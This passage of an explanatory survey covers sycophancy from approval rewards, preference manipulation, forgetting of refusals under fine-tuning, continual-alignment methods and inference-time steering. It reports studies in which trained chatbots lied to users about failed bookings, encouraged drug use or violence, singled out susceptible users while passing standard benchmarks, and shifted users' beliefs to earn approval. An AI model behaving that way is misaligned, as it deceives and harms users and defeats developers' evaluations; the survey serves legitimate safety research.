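Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor answers that agree with a user's false suggestion. For each of many factual questions containing such a suggestion, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased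 agreement on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and reduced it on the others.

So a reward model can favour agreement even without votes from a product's users. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may share the mistake. Users who vote on their own conversations are always in that position.

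It also derives the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief. In the business-plan example at w = 0.5, a penalty of 0.1 makes the two totals equal and returns the policy to an even split, still far below the 88% candour it had at w = 0.2. The developer would also need a reliable way to detect agreement, because training against an imperfect detector can lead the policy to exploit the detector's errors.

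### Experiments with user feedback as a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's test of an approval reward on live users of its Meta AI chatbot. The reward was based on the heart, or "Love Reaction", that users can attach to an answer. Only about 0.1% of answers receive one. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three versions were trained with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but different weights on hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

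| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the reward model learned to favour farewells. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and kept saying goodbye when the user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. The reward model also tended to penalise justified refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

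A 28% rise from such a low base means only about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. The helpfulness scores came from a reward model, so they don't show that users found the answers 16% less useful. But the experiment shows, in a real product, the same trade-off as the invented example. The version with a weight of 0.1 suggests that a small weight can be tolerable, although safety scores fell somewhat in both versions.

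Averages like these can hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users, because experimenting on real ones would be unethical and expensive. They started from a safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and the researchers then trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with KTO, a method similar to DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each answer.

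In one setting the chatbot had to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about wanting to take drugs or commit violence and approved of answers that supported them, so the model learned to encourage these users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion weights, developed it too.

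The team then made most users of the therapy-style chatbot respond well to sensible advice. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to recognise them from how they described themselves, and it treated everyone else properly. This policy earns the most approval because it wins thumbs-ups from both the 98% and the 2%. The descriptions at first made susceptible users sound gullible or dependent, but the team reports that other cues worked as well.

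The safeguards tested had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, though, the trained model stopped lying and instead began to cast doubt on whether the user should travel, which is harder to notice.

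These results come from simulated people whose reactions the team designed, so they show what training can learn from such feedback but not how many real users would give it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for chats that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming that strangers were persecuting the user. Severe cases of distorted belief, the most common severe kind, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations analysed. In a separate set of chats that users had voted on, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The votes came only from users who chose to vote, and the finding doesn't show that training on them would make such chats more common, but it does show that the reward would favour them.

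### When the model can change the preferences it is scored on

In the cases so far, the model learned to exploit fixed user preferences, but a model can also earn approval by changing what the user approves of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents each person's changeable state of mind as θ, which determines their reward function, R_θ. The model's actions can affect θ as well as the outside world.

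In the paper's main example, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. At first, Bob would score each showing at −100. Once converted, he would score each at +100, including, in retrospect, the one that converted him. Suppose the system shows him the content three times, and that leaving him alone would score 0.

| Whose preferences count? | Score | What the system should do |
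|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leave him alone |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Convert him |
| Bob's at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | Convert him |

"Satisfy the user" could mean any of these. A thumbs-up is closest to the last row because the user gives it after the answer has had its effect. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard RLHF also resembles that row. By that measure, even a single showing yields a net gain.

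Always following a person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, this rule requires the system to keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original preference would push him into that life and keep him there.

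Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be very useful. One of the overly cautious objectives lets the system act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, no action meets that condition. The researchers are still fairly hopeful, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

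This also weakens the case for using fresh comparisons to correct preference drift. If the model helped cause the drift, retraining on new judgements will reinforce its influence. The evidence that chatbots change people's preferences in this way is incomplete. Cheng and colleagues found that one conversation changed how people judged their own conduct. But in Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people changed their ratings about 37% of the time, with no significant difference between the four versions. Neither study followed participants to see whether they later rated answers by a different standard, which would be needed to show that a model's influence carries over into new training data.

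### Delayed ratings, blocking tests and problem reports

One response is to ask for the rating after the user has seen the results of the advice. *RLHS* (2025) shows a person or a language model a simulated outcome before they judge the conversation. If a chatbot lied about a booking, for example, the rater would see that the user had no ticket. The method relies on the simulated outcomes being realistic.

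Sharma and colleagues' data suggest that delaying ratings would help only when users notice the harm before they rate. Chats in which users had acted on the model's words or value judgements, sometimes regretting it immediately, had fewer thumbs-ups than average. Chats in which users had come to believe something false and acted on it did not, and most of those users still held the belief.

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it didn't say how it would measure this or give any results. Counting return visits would be a poor measure, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more inclined to return to the flattering model. A longer time horizon takes into account that people come to resent clickbait they briefly enjoyed, but it can also make influence more worthwhile, because the system has time to benefit from converting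 Bob.

Another response is to test for sycophancy separately and block the release if the model fails, as OpenAI now says it will. With GPT-4o, the testers' unease was right and the metrics were wrong, but a single case can't show how often such unease is a false alarm. Standard tests can also miss harmful models. Williams and colleagues found that their harmful models often scored about the same on public sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks as before training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores didn't differ at all, and adding safety data improved the scores of models that remained harmful. They recommend inspecting flagged conversations of the kind used in training, which only the developer can do.

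A single score isn't enough to measure sycophancy either. Naveed and Fain tested a mildly and a strongly sycophantic version, and both validated users 94% of the time. Under pressure, however, the mild version kept or reached the right answer 45% of the time, and the strong one 9%.

Developers can also use user feedback to find problems and leave it out of the reward. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and staff can investigate the cause before deciding what to train. Cursor uses some of its signals this way. Training then doesn't directly reward the model for pleasing whoever votes. User feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching when it recognised the GPT-4o fault within days, which gives this approach some support. But people who enjoy flattery don't report it, and neither would the users whom Williams and colleagues' model had learned to target.

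User approval can also shape a chatbot through the choice of which version to release. Han and colleagues found that their heart model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They suggest using the model to block releases that users would like less, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. A developer who trains ten candidates without any approval reward and releases the one with the most thumbs-ups is still selecting for approval, though much more weakly than by training on every vote.

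## How can an update avoid erasing earlier training?

A language model uses the same weights to solve equations, refuse dangerous requests and choose a tone, so an update that improves one of these can make another worse. Researchers call this loss *catastrophic forgetting*. For example, when Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model only on chat prompts, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 12 points.

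The cause is visible in a single training step. The step moves the weights a small distance η in the direction that most reduces the loss on the new data, L_new. To a first approximation, the loss on some older behaviour changes by

change in L_old ≈ −η · ( ∇L_old · ∇L_new )

where each ∇ is a gradient, the list of slopes of a loss with respect to every weight. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step improves both behaviours. If they point in opposing directions, the new behaviour improves and the old one gets worse. Ordinary training never calculates L_old, so the damage can build up over thousands of steps without affecting the numbers the developer is watching.

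An update can erase a model's refusals and honesty as easily as its skills. For example, a dataset of cooking questions contains no requests for help with a crime, so training on it doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse such requests.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five ordinary datasets, producing 138 new versions. In 84 of them, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The original Llama 3.1, for example, refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, it began its reply with a plan for the robbery.

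The type of data made a large difference. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 of its main runs, and two other instruction datasets did so in 18 and 15 of 21. School mathematics problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, though the mathematics problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo 2. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after training on the same mathematics problems, including in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, which had kept refusing in Cao and colleagues' runs. Training settings probably explain the disagreement. Runs that were identical except for the random seed differed by up to 26 points. A developer therefore can't infer from a dataset's subject that the dataset is safe to train on.

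Cao and colleagues also looked at what the models had lost. For each original model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a network's internal activity, to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe separated the two kinds as well as before in all 138 versions. At the last token before the answer begins, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others.

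So the information that a request is harmful survives, but it has less influence when the answer starts. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues similarly that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the step that turns recognition into refusal, and that this would explain why refusals are easy both to damage and to restore. A probe shows what information is present but not whether the model uses it, so it is good evidence that fine-tuning had not erased the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, and weaker evidence about how refusals fail.

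There is less evidence on honesty. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned models on four harmless datasets in turn and tested them on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Qwen 2.5 averaged 38.2% after training on all the examples and 50.2% after training on only the 20% with the smallest gradients. Training on a random 20% gave 38.4%, so the gain came from selecting examples with small gradients rather than from using fewer examples.

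### Replay and penalties

The most direct remedy is *replay*, which mixes old examples with the new ones:

L = L_new + ρ · L_replay

Here L_replay is the loss on the stored examples and ρ sets their weight. Replay restores the missing gradient, so a step that harms the old behaviour raises the total loss. Meta used replay for Llama 2 when a new version got worse at rhyming.

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) needs no old examples once it has measured which weights matter. If earlier training had converged, the old loss is at the bottom of a valley, and moving a weight raises it in proportion to the square of the distance and the steepness of the valley in that direction. EWC estimates the steepness for each weight i as F_i (the Fisher information) and penalises movement accordingly:

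L = L_new + (λ/2) · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ_i,old)²

Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0. The old behaviour depends heavily on the first (F = 10) and only slightly on the second (F = 0.1), and any two values that add up to 2 solve the new task. Ordinary training moves both weights to 1, which raises the old loss by ½ · (10 + 0.1), or about 5. The solution with the smallest penalty moves the first weight to 0.02 and the second to 1.98, which raises the old loss by only about 0.2.

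A third remedy penalises changes in behaviour instead of changes in weights:

L = L_new + β · KL( π ‖ π_old )

One way is to use the RLHF penalty for diverging from a reference policy, with the policy before the update as the reference. The penalty protects behaviour only on the prompts where training computes it. If those prompts are all cooking questions, the model can keep its old style of answering them while its refusals weaken.

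In the survey *Beyond Static Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) rate replay as needing a lot of storage and weight penalties as needing little. For a large language model, the order can reverse. EWC, a weight penalty method, stores an old value and an importance for every weight, which takes about 32 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes per number. A million conversations of 1,000 tokens each take up roughly 4 gigabytes as text. The harder problem with replay is obtaining and keeping the data. A company that adapts someone else's open-weight model rarely has the comparisons used to train it to refuse, and privacy rules may forbid keeping users' conversations.

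### Adapters, sparse memory and self-distillation

Another approach is to put the new learning in separate weights, as LoRA adapters do. The adapter is the product of two thin matrices, added to each original weight matrix W₀:

W = W₀ + B·A

A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original matrix. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly, but it affects every answer while it is active. Most of the weakened refusals in Cao and colleagues' study came from adapters, although adapters did less damage than full fine-tuning. On the same three instruction datasets, Llama 3.1 complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after adapter training and 53% to 84% after full fine-tuning.

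*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that LoRA learns less from new training than full fine-tuning does, but also forgets less of what the model learned before. A variant called O-LoRA trains each new adapter in directions at right angles to those of earlier adapters, to reduce interference.

Sparse memory makes the separation finer. The model contains layers with a large table of memory slots, and each token uses only a few of them. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) trains only a small selection of these slots. One way to choose them is TF-IDF, a text-search formula that favors slots the new data use often and other data use rarely. With this method, the model learned new facts with much less forgetting than with LoRA or full fine-tuning. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) compares this choice of slots with one based on KL divergence. The method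 suits facts because each fact concerns few prompts. A preference for shorter answers affects nearly every prompt, so a small set of slots may not be able to hold it.

Online Experiential Learning is a form of *self-distillation*, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher, the same model with extra text in its prompt. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, give the teacher an expert's answer c to each question x, instead of notes from past sessions:

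L = KL( π_θ(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c) )

On a set of tool-use problems, the original model solved 42% and the teacher solved 100%. Yet the teacher stayed closer to the original model (a KL divergence of 0.68) than a model trained to copy the expert answers did (1.26). A student trained by this teacher learned skills in chemistry, tool use and medicine in turn, and kept the earlier ones.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the effect of the teacher from that of training the model on its own answers. On programming problems, the model learned less and forgot more when fine-tuned on answers the teacher had written beforehand than when trained on its own.

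| Method | What the developer must keep | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old examples | Training on them again |
| EWC | Old weights, and an importance for each | Measuring importance after each task |
| KL penalty | The earlier policy | Running it during training (42% more time) |
| O-LoRA | A small adapter for every task | 3% more time |
| Sparse memory | Counts of how often data use each slot | A model with memory layers |
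| Self-distillation | Expert answers and a teacher copy of the model | Writing new answers throughout training |

The two timings come from Bach and colleagues' runs on a model with 7 billion weights.

### RL's Razor

EWC's two-weight example depends on the new task having many solutions, some of which disturb the old behaviour less than others. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning tends to find a solution that disturbs the old behaviour less, even without a penalty.

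They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they compared reinforcement learning, mostly with GRPO, with supervised fine-tuning on fixed correct answers. The reinforcement learning rewarded only success at the task and used no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, and the robot on opening and closing drawers. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the best balance each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities.

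With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill only by losing old abilities, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp loss. Increasing model size from 3 to 7 to 14 billion parameters didn't remove this trade-off.

The team needed hundreds of runs to find out what predicts forgetting, so they built a much smaller problem. They trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. The network answered with a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for a picture of an even one. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

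The best predictor of forgetting was the average of KL( π₀ ‖ π ) over the new task's inputs, where π₀ is the original model and π the trained one. A curve fitted to this quantity predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, and runs from both training methods fell on the same curve. For the language models, R² was 0.71. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well, even when weighted by Fisher information as in EWC (0.58). Changes in the network's internal activity did no better (at most 0.55).

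The team then tested whether the algorithm itself mattered. They found the correct digit labels closest to the original model's own answers and trained on those with ordinary supervised learning. That model forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. On the chemistry questions, an algorithm that learned only from the model's correct answers kept old abilities about as well as GRPO, so learning from mistakes wasn't what preserved them either.

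### Why reinforcement learning stays close

Suppose the original network, shown a picture of a 4, gives each of the five even digits a probability of 16% and each odd digit 4%. Reinforcement learning samples from these answers and rewards the even ones. If it only removes the odd answers and keeps the proportions of the rest, each even digit ends up at 20%. A supervised dataset might instead label every even picture "0", and training on it would move all the probability to that answer. Both models always answer correctly, but their KL divergence from the original, KL(π ‖ π₀), is 0.22 for the reinforcement learning model and 1.83 for the supervised one.

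No perfect solution is closer than the first. For any policy q that gives only correct answers,

KL( q ‖ π₀ ) = KL( q ‖ π₀ restricted to correct answers ) − log P₀(correct)

The last term depends only on how often the original model was right. Here that was 80%, which gives the 0.22. The other term is zero only if q keeps the original proportions.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that repeated policy-gradient steps converge to the closest perfect policy, provided that rewards are 0 or 1 and the set of possible policies has a convenient mathematical structure, which neural networks generally lack. The theorem also concerns KL( π ‖ π₀ ), whereas the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence in the other direction, though the difference was small (0.93 for the former and 0.96 for the latter). The proof doesn't explain why a larger change on digits should damage the recognition of clothing,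 and the team acknowledges that it has no explanation.

### Retaining by Doing

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning and a more cautious one about KL divergence. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on following instructions, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. After each run they tested the other tasks, together with a mathematics benchmark and two safety datasets. These are the results for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, in percentage points:

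| New task | Supervised: gain on it | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on it | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Supervised training on Countdown also reduced chat performance. The original model won 41.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4, but it won none after supervised training and 42.0% after GRPO.

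In nearly all cases, GRPO caused similarly little forgetting with and without its KL penalty, so the protection came mainly from training on the model's own current answers. Supervised training on correct answers that the model wrote before the run still caused severe forgetting, but having the model write new ones at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of it. The answers can therefore be slightly out of date, and generating them once per pass takes much less compute than generating them at every step.

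Across all their models, methods and tasks, Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. This is equivalent to an R² of 0.27, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation, compared with the R² of 0.96 in *RL's Razor*. Differences between the studies explain some of the gap. *RL's Razor* fitted a curve instead of a line, and its 0.96 comes from one small network on one task. Chen, Razin and colleagues pooled different models and tasks, and estimated each KL divergence from only 100 examples.

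Pooling matters because the same KL divergence can come with different amounts of forgetting on different tasks. On Countdown, GRPO produced a divergence of 71 in the smallest Llama model and caused no forgetting. On general knowledge, supervised training of a small Qwen model on its own earlier answers produced a divergence of only 3, but lowered its performance on other tasks by 14 points. Longer answers could explain part of this difference, since the divergence adds up over every token.

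For the two smallest models, KL divergence tracks forgetting more closely when the comparison stays within one task and model, though not consistently. GRPO always had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. Between the two kinds of supervised training, the one with the larger divergence caused more forgetting in only two of six cases. Lambert calls the KL measurement a powerful instrument for estimating forgetting. The evidence supports using it to spot an unusually disruptive run on a familiar task, but not to set one safe limit for all updates.

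Reinforcement learning also began to forget in a simplified simulation by Chen, Razin and colleagues when the new target was far from anything the policy already did. Both teams also used rewards that a program could check. A reward model that penalises justified refusals, as Meta's model of user hearts did, would train those refusals away even if the policy otherwise stayed close to its starting point.

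### Methods for a sequence of updates

LifeAlign, by Li and colleagues, combines several of these remedies for preference training. It trains a model on six datasets in turn, covering general instructions, answers people prefer to ChatGPT's or the reverse, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. It replays a sample of each earlier dataset and changes the DPO loss to

L = −( 1 − σ(r) )² · log σ(r)

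where r is the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. The new factor reduces the training on pairs the model already ranks correctly. If σ(r) is 0.9, the loss is 1% of what DPO would give.

After each dataset, LifeAlign also edits the resulting change in the adapter weights. It first removes minor components as noise. It then splits the rest into a part that lies in the directions of earlier updates, Δ_overlap, and a part at right angles to them, Δ_new, and adds to the model only

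Δ_new + λ · Δ_overlap, with λ = 0.5

An AI judge scored a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights on all six datasets after training ended. LifeAlign averaged 57.4, compared with 49.1 for replay alone, 48.7 for O-LoRA, 46.2 for EWC and 39.7 for training with no protection. Training on all six datasets at once gave 57.0, so learning them one at a time did not lower LifeAlign's average score. Without LifeAlign's new loss or its weight editing, scores on earlier datasets fell by an average of 7.0 points after the model trained on later ones. The new loss alone reduced this drop to 4.5 points, and editing the weights alone reduced it to almost zero.

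The advantage over simple replay was 8.3 points with Qwen but only 3.5 with Llama and 0.7 with Mistral. A developer who can keep old data may therefore get much of the benefit from replay alone.

Bach and colleagues' method needs no old data. It examines each batch of new examples and discards the ones most likely to cause damage:

1. It calculates the loss on every example and drops those far from the average, which leaves about 68%.
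2. For each remaining example, it measures the length of the gradient, G = ‖∇L‖, which is how strongly that example would push the weights.
3. It trains on the examples whose G is closest to the median, keeping a fifth of the original batch.

In an audit of one dataset, expected answers averaged about 12 tokens for the examples with the largest gradients and 55 for those with moderate gradients. Many of the large-gradient examples were classification tasks or short factual questions. The model gives long answers by default, so a one-word target requires a big change even if its content is harmless.

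The team trained three models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests, averaged over the four stages.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random fifth of the data | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
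| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Training on a random fifth of the examples already helps because it means less training, so that row is the fairest comparison. Capping large gradients instead of discarding the examples that produce them gave 31.2% on Qwen 2.5, which suggests that the content of those examples matters as well as the size of their gradients. The differences between O-LoRA and the new method are small compared with the variation between stages, but O-LoRA's average task score on Qwen 2.5 was five points lower. Selecting the examples adds about 50% to training time.

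The poor result for the KL penalty seems surprising given *RL's Razor*. The penalty may have been too weak, or it may have preserved behaviour on the training prompts without protecting refusals. Neither *RL's Razor* nor *Retaining by Doing* reports how well KL divergence predicts the loss of refusals, so the question remains open.

### Old behaviour that should change

All these methods assume that the old behaviour is worth keeping. If people's preferences have changed, a method that protects all of it also protects the parts that are now outdated.

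Suppose a policy gives answer A 88% of the time, but people have come to prefer B just as strongly. The policy's log-odds (the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's) are +2, and matching the new preference would require −2. If the log-odds stand in for the direction of the earlier update, the whole correction of −4 lies in that direction. LifeAlign halves it, leaving the policy at 0, an even split. LifeAlign would also halve an update that strengthened A, because its formula measures only whether an update touches the same directions as earlier ones, not whether it contradicts them or whether the contradiction is right.

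Selecting by gradient has a related problem. For this policy, a training example with answer B changes the log-odds about seven times as much as one with answer A, because the model gives B a low probability. If a fifth of the examples in a batch show the new preference, the median gradient comes from the old ones, and the filter discards the new ones. It keeps the new ones only once they make up most of the batch. The method therefore resists a change most early on, when few examples reflect it.

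EWC can't make the distinction either, because its importance values show that a weight matters to earlier behaviour but not which behaviour. Training on the model's own answers doesn't solve the problem either. Moving A from 88% to 12% takes a KL divergence of 1.5 on that prompt however the model is trained, and a policy that almost never writes B will rarely produce an example of it to reward.

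No method could learn from the new comparisons alone which changes in preference to accept and which to resist. If labellers start to prefer medical answers without warnings, they may have decided that the warnings were patronising, or they may be new labellers who don't know the risks. The data would look the same in both cases, but the developer should accept the first change and resist the second. Non-stationary DPO discounts old comparisons, so it would also discount the old ones that taught a model to refuse to help with a bank robbery. Chen, Sun and colleagues write in their survey that continual alignment has to reweight competing preferences instead of treating all earlier knowledge as equally reusable, but someone still has to choose the weights.

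Some methods make it easier to keep some of the earlier training and replace the rest. A developer can read a replay set and delete or relabel the outdated comparisons while keeping the refusals. A KL penalty can be applied only to chosen prompts, such as dangerous requests and mathematics, leaving out topics where opinion has changed. If separate adapters hold separate preferences, a developer can replace one of them. Methods that assign an importance value to each of 8 billion weights give the developer nothing comparable to edit.

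The usual measure of forgetting also favours methods that preserve too much of the earlier training. This measure, backward transfer, which Li and colleagues report, is the average change in a model's score on earlier datasets after it has learned later ones. A model that correctly gave up an outdated preference would therefore score badly. A better test would include old preferences that the new data reverse and old rules that the new data don't cover, and a method would score well by dropping those preferences and keeping those rules.

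## How can outputs be steered while the weights stay fixed?

Developers can avoid forgetting by keeping the weights fixed and changing how tokens are selected. As the frozen model generates text, a second model scores possible continuations, and the serving software raises the probabilities of those that score well. Researchers call this *inference-time alignment*. Switching the scorer off restores the original policy exactly, and a scorer fitted to newer preferences takes effect with the next answer. Developers still have to collect those preferences, and each answer takes more compute to produce.

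### Reweighting a frozen policy

The optimum of preference training multiplies a reference policy by exp(reward/β). Nothing in that formula requires the multiplication to happen during training. If π is the released policy and r a new reward, the steered policy is

π_w(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp( w · r(x,y) ) / Z(x)

where w, which equals 1/β, sets the strength of the steering.

In the running example, the frozen policy gives A 88% and B 12%, but people now prefer B by a reward difference of 1. Reweighting multiplies the odds of B by e^w. At w = 1, A still gets 73%. At w = 2 the split is even, which is the same result as retraining the released model at β = 0.5 with itself as the reference. The odds don't fully reverse, with B at 88%, until w = 4, because half of that weight is needed to cancel the old preference.

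*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a political example of the problem. A model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Steering with w = 1 and these values as scores raises the neutral answer's share to only 23%. Exaggerating the scores to 0 and 3 raises it to 69%.

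That exaggeration is the same as tripling w when there are two answers, but not when there are many, because Wang and colleagues also cap the reward. Answers above a threshold get close to the maximum reward, and answers below it get close to none. The software sets the threshold for each prompt by sampling answers from the frozen model. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers at least as good as those from the unshaped reward in 67% of comparisons.

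### Best-of-n sampling

The software can't compute the steered policy directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Best-of-n sampling is the simplest approximation:

1. The frozen model writes n complete answers to the prompt.
2. A reward model scores each one.
3. The user receives the answer with the highest score.

In the example, the user gets B whenever at least one of the n answers is B, which happens with probability 1 − 0.88ⁿ. This is 64% for n = 8 and 87% for n = 16. Reaching 99% takes about 37 answers.

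Best-of-n keeps the steered policy fairly close to the original. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use an upper bound on its KL divergence from the frozen policy of

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.2 for n = 8 and 3.2 for n = 64.

Best-of-n uses extra compute and delays the response, because the server generates n answers, discards all but one, and shows the user nothing until the last is finished. Mudgal and colleagues reduce both problems by selecting in blocks. The model writes several versions of the next few tokens, the software keeps the best, and the model continues from there, so users can start reading after the first block. In their tests, this reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-n with up to ten times fewer samples. But it requires a way to score unfinished answers.

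### Why unfinished answers are hard to score

A reward model learns from complete answers. Suppose a user asks about combining two cleaning products, and the answer so far is "Mixing them is". It may continue with "dangerous" or "fine", so the value of those three words depends on what the model is likely to write next.

The exact rule for choosing the next token t follows from the formula for whole answers:

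π_w(t | x, text so far) ∝ π(t | x, text so far) · average of exp( w · r(x,y) )

The average covers every way the frozen model might complete the answer after adding t, which is too many to list. Methods that steer token by token therefore replace the average with something easier to compute, as Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*.

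Guiding by average reward can give different probabilities from the exact rule. Suppose the frozen model is equally likely to begin with "Yes" or "No". After "Yes", half of the endings score 2 and half score 0. After "No", every ending scores 1. The average reward is 1 in both cases, so a guide that uses average reward leaves the split at 50%. The exact rule compares averages of exp(reward), which at w = 1 are 4.19 for "Yes" and 2.72 for "No", so it begins with "Yes" 61% of the time. It favours "Yes", despite the risk of a 0, because it also steers the rest of the output towards the endings that score 2.

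### ARGS and controlled decoding

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, apply an ordinary reward model to the unfinished text as if it were a complete answer. For each new token:

1. The frozen model proposes its k most likely candidates.
2. The reward model scores the text so far with each candidate added.
3. The software adds w times that reward to the model's own score for the candidate.
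4. It picks the candidate with the highest total, or samples in proportion to exp(total).

With k = 10, a 128-token answer requires 1,280 reward scores. On a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.6% compared with always picking the most likely token, and GPT-4 rated its answers as at least as good in 64% of comparisons. The GPT-4 result is better evidence because the model that scored the reward also steered the answers.

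Controlled decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, handles unfinished answers by training a separate network, the value function V, to predict the average final reward if the frozen model completes the text. There are two ways to train V. The first is to sample complete answers and train V to predict the final reward from every earlier point in each answer. The second uses the fact that the value of a text must equal the average value one token later, weighted by the model's probabilities. It trains V to satisfy this rule at every step and to match the true reward at the end. This second method can learn from answers that other models wrote.

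During generation, the software multiplies each token's probability by exp(w · V), which takes one call to the value function per token. Mudgal and colleagues also report that a value function trained for one model improved another model's answers without further training.

Independent comparisons don't show that any one method is clearly best. Chittepu and colleagues steered models with 3 billion weights and found controlled decoding the strongest of three token-level methods, which they attribute to its training on unfinished text. Yet on Llama, all three gave safer but less helpful answers than the unsteered model, as measured by the study's scoring models. Wang and colleagues found the opposite order on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. ARGS raised the average reward on one dataset from 1.62 to 2.97, while controlled decoding brought no improvement. Both methods helped on a Qwen model of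 the same size. A value function suits the task better in principle, but it is another network whose training can fail.

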